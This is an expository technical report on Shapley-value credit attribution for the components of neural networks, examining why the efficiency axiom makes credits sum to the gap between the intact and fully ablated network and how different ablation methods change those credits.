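# The Shapley efficiency axiom and the fully ablated network

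## Shapley values for the components of a network

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group that produced it together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, and researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks and the nervous systems of animals. In these applications, the members of the group are the parts of the network, and the total comes from a score, such as the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly. Each part's share of the total is its credit.

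The rule satisfies efficiency, which means that the credits add up exactly to a fixed total. For a network, this total is the intact network's score minus its score with every part removed. A network without its parts usually does nothing intelligible, so the total is harder to interpret than in the economic games for which Shapley designed the rule.

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* for experiments that damage several parts of a network at once. They tried it on a computer model from neurophysiology and on data from experiments that reversibly switch off brain regions. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* to give each unit of a network a map of its contributions across the pixels or words of the output, whereas earlier work gave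 each unit a single number.

### Components, ablation and coalitions

A component is any part of a network that a researcher chooses to treat as one unit. It can be a neuron, a filter (a small pattern detector in an image-recognition network), an attention head (a unit that moves information between words in a language model) or a region of a brain. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treats each of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier, as a component. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) divides a single attention head into three components, one for each kind of signal it handles.

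To ablate a component is to remove its influence by replacing its output with something uninformative. Lesions and gene knockouts are the biological counterparts. Ghorbani and Zou replace a filter's output with its average over a set of images, because a zero would disturb the average signal that the layer passes on. Saurez and colleagues instead substitute the same component's activity on a contrasting prompt, so a head working on the capital of France receives some signals that belong to the capital of Italy. The reference state consists of these replacements and whatever is still running when every component is ablated.

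The experimenter does not retrain the network after an ablation. Ghorbani and Zou explain that even light retraining for each combination of missing filters would take too much computation. Retraining is also undesirable in principle, because the remaining components could take over the work of the missing ones, and the score would then describe a different network.

The simplest experiment is to ablate one component from the intact network and record the drop in score, called the component's leave-one-out effect. This can mislead badly when two components can do the same job, because removing either one alone doesn't lower the score and both look useless. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, describe this problem in genetics, where duplicate genes and alternative pathways often hide the effect of a single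 knockout. They address it by knocking out genes in combination.

A coalition S is a set of components that stay intact while the experimenter ablates all the others. The performance function V gives the measured score V(S) for each coalition. If N is the set of all components, V(N) is the intact score. The empty coalition ∅ contains no components, so V(∅) is the score when every component is ablated. The gap is the difference V(N) − V(∅).

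V can be almost any measurement. Ghorbani and Zou treat it as a black box that takes in a network and returns a number, which might be accuracy or the disparity in accuracy between groups of people. In one of the experiments that Kaufman and colleagues analyse, the components are eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and V is the number of times a worm reached the peak concentration of an attractive chemical minus the number of times it reached a control spot on the opposite side of the plate.

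From here on, this report uses a small invented example. A classifier with three components, A, B and C, sorts images into ten equally common classes. Its accuracy in each of the eight coalitions is as follows.

| Intact components | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| A | 10 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 10 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A and C | 30 |
| A and B | 50 |
| A, B and C | 90 |

Chance accuracy is 10%, because a network that gives the same answer to every image is right one time in ten. No component alone raises accuracy above chance, and neither do B and C together without A. A could be an early stage of processing that both B and C depend on. The leave-one-out effects are 80 percentage points for A, 60 for B and 40 for C. They add up to 180 points, twice the accuracy of the whole network, so they cannot be shares of it.

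### The formula

The Shapley value replaces the single comparison with an average over many. For a given order of the components, we start with all of them ablated, restore them one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step. The change when a component is restored is its marginal contribution to the coalition of components already in place. A component's Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders, of which there are six for three components.

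| Order of restoring | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 36.67 | 26.67 | 16.67 |

These averages are the Shapley values. Before rounding they sum to exactly 80, the gap between 90 and 10. In symbols, for n components,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[V(P_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - V(P_i(R))\Big],$$

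where $\phi_i$ is the credit of component i, R runs over all n! orders, and $P_i(R)$ is the set of components that come before i in the order R.

Many orders repeat the same comparison. Whether B or C came back first makes no difference to what A adds once both are in place. Collecting the repeats turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\Big].$$

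Here |S| is the number of components in S. The weight is a count of orders, as *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains: the members of S can come before i in |S|! ways, the remaining components can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and dividing by n! turns the count into a fraction of all orders. For three components the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of the other two. The credit of A is then

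$$\phi_A = \tfrac13(10-10) + \tfrac16(50-10) + \tfrac16(30-10) + \tfrac13(90-10) = 36.67.$$

For each coalition size, from the empty coalition to the one that lacks only i, the weights sum to 1/n. A component's effect on a nearly empty network therefore counts as much toward its credit as its effect on a nearly complete one.

Credits can be negative. In the worm experiments, the neuron pair ASH had a negative credit for chemotaxis (movement towards a chemical), meaning that the animals would on average do better at the task without it. Kaufman and colleagues find this plausible because other experiments link ASH to the avoidance of toxic chemicals.

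The exact calculation needs a score for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions, which is feasible for three components but not for thousands. Even eight neuron pairs form 256 coalitions. The experimenters had measured 31 of these, and Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rest. With an artificial network the experimenter can run any coalition, so Ghorbani and Zou draw random orders of the components and average over the sample. When they ablated the 10 filters with the highest estimated Shapley values, the accuracy of Inception-v3 fell from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters did not change the accuracy.

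### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is one sensible procedure among several, and the usual case for it rests on axioms. Shapley framed them in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988), the opening chapter of a volume in Shapley's honour, describes the original proposal as a way to put a number on the worth of playing a game. Applied to the components of a network, the axioms are:

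- Efficiency: the credits of all the components sum to the gap, V(N) − V(∅).
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them get equal credit.
- Null component: a component whose presence never changes the score of any coalition gets zero credit.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each component's credit for it is the same weighted sum of its credits for those two.

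The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, because its efficiency axiom also covers players who contribute nothing.

Symmetry and the null-component axiom are close to common sense. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, which applies the method to every neuron and connection, compares them to fairness among people who share an office and its energy bill, where whoever used no energy should pay nothing. Linearity is more technical but useful in practice. Accuracy is an average over test images, so a component's credit for accuracy is the average of its credits on the individual images. Ghorbani and Zou imagine several hospitals that use the same diagnostic network and may not share patient data. Each hospital can compute the credits on its own patients, and adding the results gives the credits for all the patients together.

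Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Shapley proved this for games, and Ghorbani and Zou extend the proof to networks. The argument starts with an all-or-nothing score, which equals 1 when every component in some group is intact and 0 otherwise. Components outside the group never affect this score, so they get no credit. Those inside are interchangeable, so they split the credit of 1 equally. Any performance function is a weighted sum of such scores plus a constant, so linearity determines its credits too.

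The three-component classifier's accuracy can be split up in this way. Forty points require both A and B, 20 require both A and C, and another 20 require all three. The other 10 remain whatever the experimenter ablates, and no component gets credit for them. A gets half of the 40, half of the first 20 and a third of the second 20, which again adds up to 36.67.

The games Shapley had in mind look rather like this classifier. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) works through the case of a landlord who owns a cornfield but does no farm work, and peasants who own no land. The landlord and the peasants can grow corn only together. Suppose there are two peasants, and that one working the field brings in 60 sacks of corn while both together bring in 90. The landlord adds 0 sacks when joining first, 60 when joining second and 90 when joining last, for an average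 of 50. The peasants get 20 each. Component A is in the landlord's position, and B and C are like two peasants of unequal strength.

The two cases differ in the empty coalition. With no workers, no corn is harvested, so the payoff is zero, and that zero needs no interpretation. Game theorists include v(∅) = 0 in the definition of a game. *TopoSHAP* (2026) and similar machine learning papers still do this, so efficiency means that the credits sum to v(N). Kaufman and colleagues adopt the same convention for lesions and knockouts. In a lecture on the method at the University of Washington, Lee (2022) instead writes the total as a difference, v(N) − v(∅) in the present notation.

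With A, B and C all ablated, the classifier still returns an answer for every image. Its accuracy is 10%, so the credits for A, B and C sum to 80 points rather than 90. But these answers don't depend on the images, and the 10% reflects only the number of classes. This raises the question of why credit should be measured from that baseline.

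## Why the credits sum to the gap between the intact and the fully ablated network

The 10% baseline follows from using marginal contributions and isn't a separate choice. Each marginal contribution is a difference between two scores, and in every order the first difference starts from the score of the fully ablated network.

### How the sum telescopes

Take the order A, B, C. Restoring A leaves the classifier's accuracy at 10%, restoring B raises it to 50%, and restoring C raises it to 90%. The three marginal contributions add up to

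$$(10-10)+(50-10)+(90-50)=90-10=80.$$

Each score along the way enters the sum twice with opposite signs, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next. Only the last score and the first survive, and mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For any order $i_1,\dots,i_n$, let $S_k$ be the coalition of the first k components, so that $S_0=\emptyset$ and $S_n=N$. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[V(S_k)-V(S_{k-1})\big]=V(S_n)-V(S_0)=V(N)-V(\emptyset).$$

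The right-hand side is the same for every order, so all six orders of A, B and C give 80 points. Their average is therefore also 80 points, which proves efficiency.

Leave-one-out effects don't telescope, because each is measured from the intact network. For the classifier, they are 90 − 10, 90 − 30 and 90 − 50. The 90 is added three times and nothing cancels, so the sum is 180.

The proof works for any weighting of the orders. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a rule that favours some orders and forbids others. In one experiment, the rule assigns values to training examples and requires a copy to come after its original. The credits still sum to the gap, because the contributions within each permitted order do. The Shapley value weights all orders equally to satisfy symmetry.

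Saurez and colleagues apply this to the three components of an attention head. The credits sum to the head's score when all three carry signals from the original prompt, minus its score when all three carry signals from the contrasting prompt. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) applies it to data valuation, where the players are training examples. Their values sum to the model's performance with the full dataset minus its performance with no data.

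### The convention that an empty coalition is worth nothing

Many other works give the total as v(N) alone, which is correct in game theory because v(∅) = 0 by convention. Shapley's original paper, republished as *A value for n-person games* (2009), builds on the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and assumes that a characteristic function, which gives the worth of each coalition, describes a game adequately. In the lecture notes *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012), a game is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, so a three-player game has seven. The classifier has eight scores because the empty coalition, the fully ablated network, also has a score, which is 10%.

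Subtracting V(∅) from every coalition's score makes the empty coalition score 0, as the convention requires. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) do this in *HarsanyiNet*, for a network that computes the Shapley values of its own inputs. They define V(S) as the output when only the inputs in S are visible, minus the output when every input is masked. For the classifier, the same subtraction changes the intact score to 80 and the empty score to 0, but leaves the credits unchanged. *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* (2023) explains that each marginal contribution is the difference between two scores, so a constant added to every score cancels.

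The subtraction removes the level of performance. A network that rises from 10% to 90% as its components are restored gets the same credits as one that rises from 0% to 80%, if the gains along the way are the same. A reader also needs V(N) or V(∅) to know how well the network performs.

Another option is to keep V(∅) as a separate term that belongs to no component. Pei (2018), in *Shapley, LIME and SHAP*, compares two methods that explain a model's prediction by its input features. SHAP adds an intercept equal to v(∅), so the intercept and the credits sum to the full prediction. For the classifier that would be 10 + 36.67 + 26.67 + 16.67 = 90, up to rounding. LIME fits an additive model to the predictions for partly masked inputs, and the original version has no intercept, even though v(∅) may not be zero. Such a fit can credit features that do nothing. Suppose the score is 10 for all eight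 coalitions of three components. An additive fit with no intercept and equal weight on every coalition gives each component a credit of 5.

The baseline can be large when the score is a prediction. In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) test attribution rules on models of Californian house prices, where v(∅) is the average predicted price. They write that v(∅) "is generally nonzero and must be treated explicitly" in such problems. For a house that the model prices below the average, the gap is negative, so the credits sum to a negative number. If the credits summed to v(N) instead, their total would be positive and would not show that the house's features lower the prediction.

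### Why the credits cannot sum to V(N)

Requiring the credits to sum to V(N), with the measured scores left unchanged, conflicts with the null-component axiom. Suppose a network has the same score c for every coalition, such as a ruined classifier that is right 10% of the time whatever the experimenter ablates. No component ever changes the score, so every component is null and must get zero credit. The credits then sum to zero, which equals V(N) only if c is zero. Requiring the credits to sum to the gap avoids this conflict, because the gap is c − c = 0.

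One could reply that constant scores are freak cases and exclude them. Linearity extends the problem to every score with a non-zero V(∅), because any performance function splits into two parts:

$$V(S)=\big[V(S)-V(\emptyset)\big]+V(\emptyset).$$

The part in brackets, V(S) − V(∅), is zero for the empty coalition and V(N) − V(∅) for the intact network, so its credits must sum to V(N) − V(∅) under either version of the axiom. The second part, V(∅), is constant, so every component is null and gets no credit. By linearity, each component's credit for V is the sum of its credits for the two parts, so the credits for V total V(N) − V(∅). They cannot also total V(N) unless V(∅) is zero. For the classifier, the credits would have to total both 80 and 90.

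If we give up linearity, a rule could compute the Shapley values and then divide V(∅) equally among the components that are not null. The classifier's credits would become 40, 30 and 20, which sum to 90, and a null component would still get nothing. But some components matter for one image and are null for another, so the credit for overall accuracy would no longer be the average of the credits on individual images. The rule would also still fail for a constant score, because every component would be null and none could receive the total.

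Shapley's own efficiency axiom has the same limit. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the axiom applies to any coalition T such that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, meaning that players outside T never affect the value. The payoffs of T's members must then sum to v(T). If the score is constant, the empty coalition meets this condition. It has no members, so its payoffs sum to zero and the axiom requires v(∅) = 0. Narahari uses the same convention for players outside T, each of whom is worth v({i}) = v(∅) = 0 alone, whereas a null component of the classifier would score 10% alone. Replacing v(T) with v(T) − v(∅) repairs the axiom and leaves it unchanged for Shapley's games, where v(∅) = 0.

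The same slip occurs in data valuation. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) gives validation accuracy as a common choice of the scoring function U and counts the empty set among the subsets of the data. It then requires the values to sum to the score of the whole dataset "for every U", which again fails when U is a nonzero constant.

### The axioms and proof in Neuron Shapley

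Neuron Shapley contains the same conflict. Ghorbani and Zou set out to "partition overall performance metric V(N)" among a network's elements, and they give an equation in which the credits sum to V(N). They then list three desirable properties, which correspond to the null-component, symmetry and linearity axioms, and present the Shapley formula as the only one that satisfies "all these properties".

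If this means the three listed properties, the statement is false, because leave-one-out effects also have all three. A null component has no leave-one-out effect, interchangeable components have equal effects, and the effect on a sum of two scores is the sum of the effects on each. Yet for the classifier, the leave-one-out effects are very different from the Shapley values. Doubling every Shapley value also preserves the three properties, so singling out the Shapley value requires some condition on the total.

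If the partition of V(N) counts as a fourth requirement, no rule can meet all four when V(∅) is non-zero. Ghorbani and Zou's own illustration is such a case. It has two neurons that improve performance when both are present or both absent, and harm it when only one is present. If accuracy is 90% with both or neither and 50% with one, whichever neuron is restored first lowers accuracy by 40 points, and the other raises it by 40. Each neuron's Shapley value is therefore (−40 + 40)/2 = 0, and the credits sum to the gap, which is also zero. An equal partition of V(N) would give each neuron 45 points, although the network is just as accurate without the pair.

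Their uniqueness proof, in an appendix, starts from all-or-nothing scores, one for each group R of neurons. They present it as a proof from the three properties, but they also assume that the credits for each score "divide" its intact value of 1. The condition on the total is therefore an extra premise here. It is harmless for a non-empty group, because that group's score is zero in the fully ablated network.

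The proof then expresses V as a weighted sum of these scores over all groups R ⊆ N, including the empty group. Every coalition contains the empty group, so that group's all-or-nothing score is always 1, and its weight in the sum is V(∅). For the classifier, that weight is 10, and the weights of all the groups add up to 90. The credit of neuron i is a sum over only the groups that contain i. No neuron belongs to the empty group, so its term drops out, a step the proof leaves unstated, and the remaining weights add up to 80.

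Dropping the term is correct because every neuron is null for a constant score, so the term adds nothing to any neuron's credit. But then no neuron receives any of the constant score's intact value of 1, which contradicts the premise that the credits sum to the intact value. The formula at the end of the proof is the correct Shapley value, and its credits sum to V(N) − V(∅) rather than to the V(N) that Ghorbani and Zou set out to partition.

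The standard proof avoids the difficulty because it doesn't have to handle a constant score. Narahari builds every game from the all-or-nothing scores of non-empty groups only, as does *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979). With three players, that gives seven building blocks for seven numbers. A measured score has an eighth number, the score of the fully ablated network, so it needs an eighth block, the constant. The null-component axiom gives every component zero credit for this block, so the four axioms also determine a unique rule for measured scores, as long as the credits must sum to the gap.

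### How the empty score affects each credit

V(∅) affects a component's credit only through the orders where that component comes first. Each component comes first in 1/n of the orders, so V(∅) enters its Shapley value with weight −1/n. If V(∅) changes by d and every other score stays fixed, each of the n credits changes by −d/n. Their sum therefore changes by −d, the same amount as the gap.

The table shows this for the classifier. In the second row we subtract 10 from all eight scores, and in the last two rows we overwrite only the score of the empty coalition.

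| Treatment of the scores | V(∅) | V(N) | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 10 | 90 | 36.67 | 26.67 | 16.67 | 80 |
| 10 subtracted from every score | 0 | 80 | 36.67 | 26.67 | 16.67 | 80 |
| V(∅) alone set to 0 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| V(∅) alone set to 70 | 70 | 90 | 16.67 | 6.67 | −3.33 | 20 |

The second and third rows both satisfy the textbook convention, but only the second leaves the credits unchanged. The third sets only V(∅) to zero, which makes the credits sum to V(N) by adding 3.33 points to each component's credit. This change would also give credit to a null component. Suppose the classifier had a fourth component, D, that never changes the score, so its Shapley value is zero. If V(∅) is set to 0 while D's solo score stays at 10%, restoring D first appears to add 10 points. D comes first in a quarter of the orders, so it receives 2.5 points.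 The axioms still hold for the altered scores, because D is null only in the measured scores.

In all four rows, A is 10 points ahead of B and 20 ahead of C, because shifting every credit by the same amount preserves their differences and ranking. The shift can change a credit's sign, and C's becomes negative once V(∅) exceeds 60. It also changes percentage shares, with A's rising from 46% of the measured total to 83% in the last row.

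V(N) has the same kind of influence, since each component comes last in 1/n of the orders. Raising any other coalition's score raises the credits of its members and lowers those of everyone else. Pei gives a formula, from a 1988 result, that separates the two kinds of influence. Each Shapley value is an equal share of the gap plus a correction, and the corrections sum to zero. For the classifier, the equal share is 26.67 points, and the corrections are +10 for A, 0 for B and −10 for C. The corrections depend only on coalitions that are neither empty nor complete, so the two scores that fix the total under efficiency don't affect the differences between the components' credits.

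*FastSHAP* (2021), which trains a model to estimate Shapley values quickly, makes a similar equal adjustment. Its raw estimates may not sum to the gap, so it adds an equal share of the discrepancy to each one. If the total is right, this never moves the estimates farther from the true values, measured by squared distance. Applying the step to the classifier's exact credits with V(N) as the target, instead of the gap, would change them to 40, 30 and 20.

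Errors in measuring V(∅) are fairly harmless for the same reason. If the fully ablated classifier scores 13% on a small test set instead of its true 10%, each credit falls by one point and the ranking stays the same. But the −d/n rule applies only when V(∅) alone changes. Changing what replaces the ablated components usually also changes the scores of the intermediate coalitions, which can reorder the credits.

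With many components, the shift is tiny. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, so even a change of 74 percentage points in V(∅), the network's entire accuracy, would move each credit by only 0.0043 points. Ghorbani and Zou test the network on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, so chance accuracy is about 0.1%, and treating V(∅) as zero shifts each filter's credit by only about 0.000006 points. Their main aim was to find the 100 most important filters, which depends only on the ranking. Their algorithm also seldom uses V(∅), because it stops ablating once the score falls below a threshold.

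The shift looks less negligible next to an ordinary filter's credit. If the gap is about 74 points, the average credit is only 0.0043 points. The ratio of the shift to the average credit is d divided by the gap, however many components there are. Ghorbani and Zou find that a few filters have large credits while most are close to zero, so a change in V(∅) could reverse the sign of many small credits while hardly affecting the large ones.

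Their other network, SqueezeNet, has 2,976 filters and identifies gender in photographs of celebrities with 98% accuracy. The test images divide roughly 40 to 60 between the two classes, so if the fully ablated network gives every face the same answer, it is right about 40% or 60% of the time, and the credits should sum to about 58 or 38 points rather than 98. Treating V(∅) as zero would add between 0.013 and 0.020 points to each filter's credit, which is more than the tolerance of 0.01 points in one of Ghorbani and Zou's runs on this network. When credit is divided among the three components of an attention head, as in the work of Saurez and colleagues, an error in V(∅) would change each credit by a third of that error.

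## What remains when every component is ablated

A network component can't be absent the way a peasant can be absent from Shapley's cornfield, because the next layer can't compute anything without a number from it. When the component is ablated, the experimenter has to supply that number. A network with every component ablated therefore still has an output for every input, and V(∅) is the score of that network.

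Research on circuits depends on the same score. A circuit is a small set of components that carries out a particular task in a language model. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and calculate its faithfulness, the share of the gap that the circuit recovers:

$$\text{faithfulness}(S)=\frac{V(S)-V(\emptyset)}{V(N)-V(\emptyset)}.$$

The fully ablated model scores 0 on this scale by definition, regardless of its output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the zero point from a model in which every component is fixed at its average activation. *MechRL* (2026) instead overwrites all roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with signals from a different prompt. Two circuits that are both 80% faithful may therefore have recovered 80% of quite different gaps between the ablated and full models.

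### The system that each replacement leaves running

The simplest way to ablate a component is to replace its output with zero. If an image classifier's listed components carry all the information from the image, zeroing them all leaves only the constants in the remaining layers, so the classifier gives the same output for every image.

A language model can still predict the next word when every component is set to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the model as a shared channel. Each word enters the channel first, and then attention heads and MLP blocks (layers of ordinary neurons) read from it and add their outputs to it. If all of these outputs are zero, the channel still holds the words, and the model predicts the next word from the current word alone. The gap in performance between the full model and the ablated one measures what the heads and MLP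 blocks add to a guess based on one word.

Li and Subramani call zero arbitrary because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation, which substitutes the average, removes only the deviation. The average carries no information about the current prompt, but it may keep later layers in their working range. A head can be credited for supplying the average when the reference is zero, but not when the reference is the average itself, because the average is then still present after the head is ablated.

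What mean ablation removes depends on the text used to compute the averages. Li and Subramani average each component's activation at each word position over altered versions of the prompts for one task. Some of their tasks are multiple-choice questions in a fixed format, so the averages probably still carry the information that the answer is a letter. A fully ablated model could then guess among the letters, and no component would get credit for recognising the format. If the averages came from unrelated text, recognising the format would count towards the performance gap between the intact and fully ablated models, and the components would share credit for it.

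In resample ablation, a component keeps the activation it had on some other input. If every component of the ten-class classifier takes its activation from the same randomly chosen image, the fully ablated classifier gives the answer the intact classifier would give for that image. It is right 10% of the time, however good the intact classifier is, because its answer doesn't depend on the image it is supposed to classify. If each component takes its activation from a different image, the result is a combination of activations that no single image would produce. In both cases, the replaced components still pass on normal activations. For this reason, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats a circuit's accuracy under resampling as an upper bound on what the circuit could do alone.

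With a contrasting prompt, the experimenter chooses the other input so that the right answer changes. The fully ablated model then favours an answer that is wrong for the original prompt. When Saurez and colleagues transplanted activations from such a prompt in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, the probability of the right name fell to 0.0. Its logit, the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities, was 7.34 below that of the wrong name.

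Replacing every component's activations with those from a contrasting prompt can make the gap between the intact and fully ablated scores larger than the intact score itself. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) measures performance as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the contrasting answer. If the two prompts mirror each other, the fully ablated score is about as far below zero as the intact score is above it, and Shapley credits would sum to about twice the intact score. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often a model prefers the correct answer to the contrasting one. On that measure, a model running entirely on the contrasting prompt should score about 0, and a model with no information about either prompt should score about 0.5. If the intact model is nearly perfect, the gap is therefore about 1 when the reference is the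 contrasting prompt and about 0.5 when the reference carries no information about either prompt.

The last replacement, which Li and Subramani list as optimal ablation, is a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. When every component is replaced by such a constant, the network's output is the best it can produce without using the input. This gives the gap an unusually clear meaning, the improvement over an uninformed guess. But the constants that work best when one component is missing may not work best when all of them are. The experimenter must either fit new constants for every coalition, which starts to resemble retraining, or accept constants that are optimal only for some coalitions.

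The table shows the five replacements applied to the ten-class classifier, assuming that the listed components carry all the information from the image. In the fourth row, the contrasting image always belongs to a different class, and the classifier's errors are spread evenly across the other classes.

| Replacement | Fully ablated classifier | V(∅) (%) | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
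| Zero | Same answer to every image | 10 | Everything the components supply, including steady signals |
| Mean activation | Same answer to every image | 10 | Use of the differences between images |
| Activations from one random image | Ordinary answers about the wrong image | 10 | Use of this image rather than any other |
| Activations from a contrasting image | Ordinary answers about the wrong image | about 1 | Ability to tell this image from its contrast |
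| Optimised constants | Best uninformed guess | 10 | Improvement over that guess |

Four of the five give the same V(∅) and the same gap of 80 points, although the systems differ. If the classes were unequal in size, even systems that always output a single class could score differently from one another, depending on the class.

### The same total with different credits

The choice of replacement also affects the score of every partly ablated network. Suppose the scores for A, B and C so far came from zero ablation, and B also receives the image through a connection that bypasses A. Replacing A's output with zeros pushes B out of its working range, so B fails whenever A is ablated. The experimenter then repeats the measurements with mean activations, and B still works when A is ablated.

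| Intact components | Accuracy with zeros (%) | Accuracy with means (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| B and C | 10 | 70 |
| A and C | 30 | 30 |
| A and B | 50 | 70 |
| A, B and C | 90 | 90 |

For B, the Shapley formula now gives

$$\phi_B=\tfrac13(50-10)+\tfrac16(70-10)+\tfrac16(70-10)+\tfrac13(90-30)=53.33.$$

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
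| Credit with zeros | 36.67 | 26.67 | 16.67 | 80 |
| Credit with means | 13.33 | 53.33 | 13.33 | 80 |

A drops from first place to a tie for last, and B's credit doubles. B's leave-one-out effect is 60 points in both cases, because the network with only A and C intact scores 30% either way. The order of the credits changes even though V(∅) and V(N) stay fixed, whereas a change in V(∅) alone could not have reordered them. Efficiency holds exactly in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer either set of credits.

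Researchers have studied this problem more closely for the inputs of a model than for its components. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give an example with two inputs and the output

$$f(x_p,x_q)=w\,(x_p-2)(x_q-3).$$

When the inputs are 3 and 4, the output is w. If the inputs are replaced with 2 and 3 respectively when absent, the output is zero unless both are present, so each input gets a credit of 0.5w. If each is replaced with 1 instead, the output is 2w with both inputs absent, −2w with only the first present and −w with only the second. The credits become −w and 0, which sum to w − 2w, so efficiency holds again. But the "empty" model now has twice the output of the full one, and the second input's credit has fallen from half the full output to zero.

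The right reference value can be read from the formula in this example but not from a trained network, so Ren and colleagues propose a test for it. A good reference value should remove the effects that depend on an input without creating new ones. They measure the remaining and new effects as a ratio, where lower is better. On images of handwritten digits, the ratio is 1.17 when the reference values are zeros and 0.30 when they are averages. On small colour photographs the order reverses, with 0.66 for zeros and 0.80 for averages. Reference values learned for each network do better than both, at 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs. The test assumes that the simplest account of a network's behaviour is correct, which is reasonable, but the Shapley axioms don't require it.

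In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compare 26 methods that explain a model by removing its inputs. They argue that only one kind of removal agrees with the axioms of probability. This method averages the model's output over the values that the missing inputs could take, given the inputs that are present. With every input missing, the result is the model's average prediction, which is easy to interpret. The method doesn't transfer well to components, though. The activations of early layers usually determine those of later layers, so if the early layers are intact, a missing later component can only take the value it would have had anyway. The method would then restore the component instead of ablating it.

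### Comparisons of ablation methods in language models

Experiments can partly settle whether credits change places in real networks as they do for A, B and C. Several recent papers repeat an experiment with a second kind of ablation, and many of the results are similar under both. Li and Subramani ablated circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks in five language models on six tasks. In their main setting, the drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics problems. Ablating them lowered performance on those problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

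Some of this agreement arises because the average activation in some models is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero ablation to replacing activations with a single average taken over all units. In five families of models, the performance drops under the two methods had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. The average activation in those models is within about a thousandth of zero, so the two methods make nearly the same change. In GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

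Ablation methods can also identify the same components as important but differ on how much those components matter. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether separate groups of neurons support separate abilities. All three of its ablation methods support this, because ablating the neurons for one ability always hurts that ability more than the others. But for language, accuracy dropped by 19.6 when the replacement activations came from a contrasting input and by 6.2 when they were averages. That sort of difference doesn't change a ranking, but it may change credits that are meant to be shares of a fixed total.

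Most of these experiments ablate only a small part of a model. The Shapley value weights every coalition size equally, so about half of a component's value comes from networks that have lost more than half of their components. There is less evidence about these networks, and it is less reassuring. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaces damaged weights with either zeros or the average of their row or column. Row and column averages change the generated text more than zeros do in some respects, and the variation is greatest under full ablation.

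*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tests selected attention heads both by ablating them and by ablating all the others. Zero ablation is the harsher method, and it makes the second kind of test more erratic. In one Llama model, a control selection of heads retained 69.9% of the full model's accuracy when every other head was zeroed, yet zeroing the selection reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. According to the paper, this may be because zeroing so many heads removes interference, or because the model has spare heads that can do the same work.

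*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation against the objection that it puts a network into unnatural states. It argues that such states should hurt performance far more often than they help, so a circuit that still performs well has passed a hard test. This argument is sensible for circuits, but it doesn't carry over to Shapley credits, because restoring a component also ends any disruption its replacement caused, and the resulting improvement counts towards the component's credit. Much of A's credit in the zero-ablation scores above comes from this effect.

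### An attention head with an intelligible empty state

Part of this trouble does not arise for the head that Saurez and colleagues divide into three components, the query, key and value signals. Queries and keys together determine how much weight the head gives to each word so far, and values are the information it copies from those words. The performance function measures how far the head's output points in the direction that separates one answer from another, such as "Paris" from "Rome".

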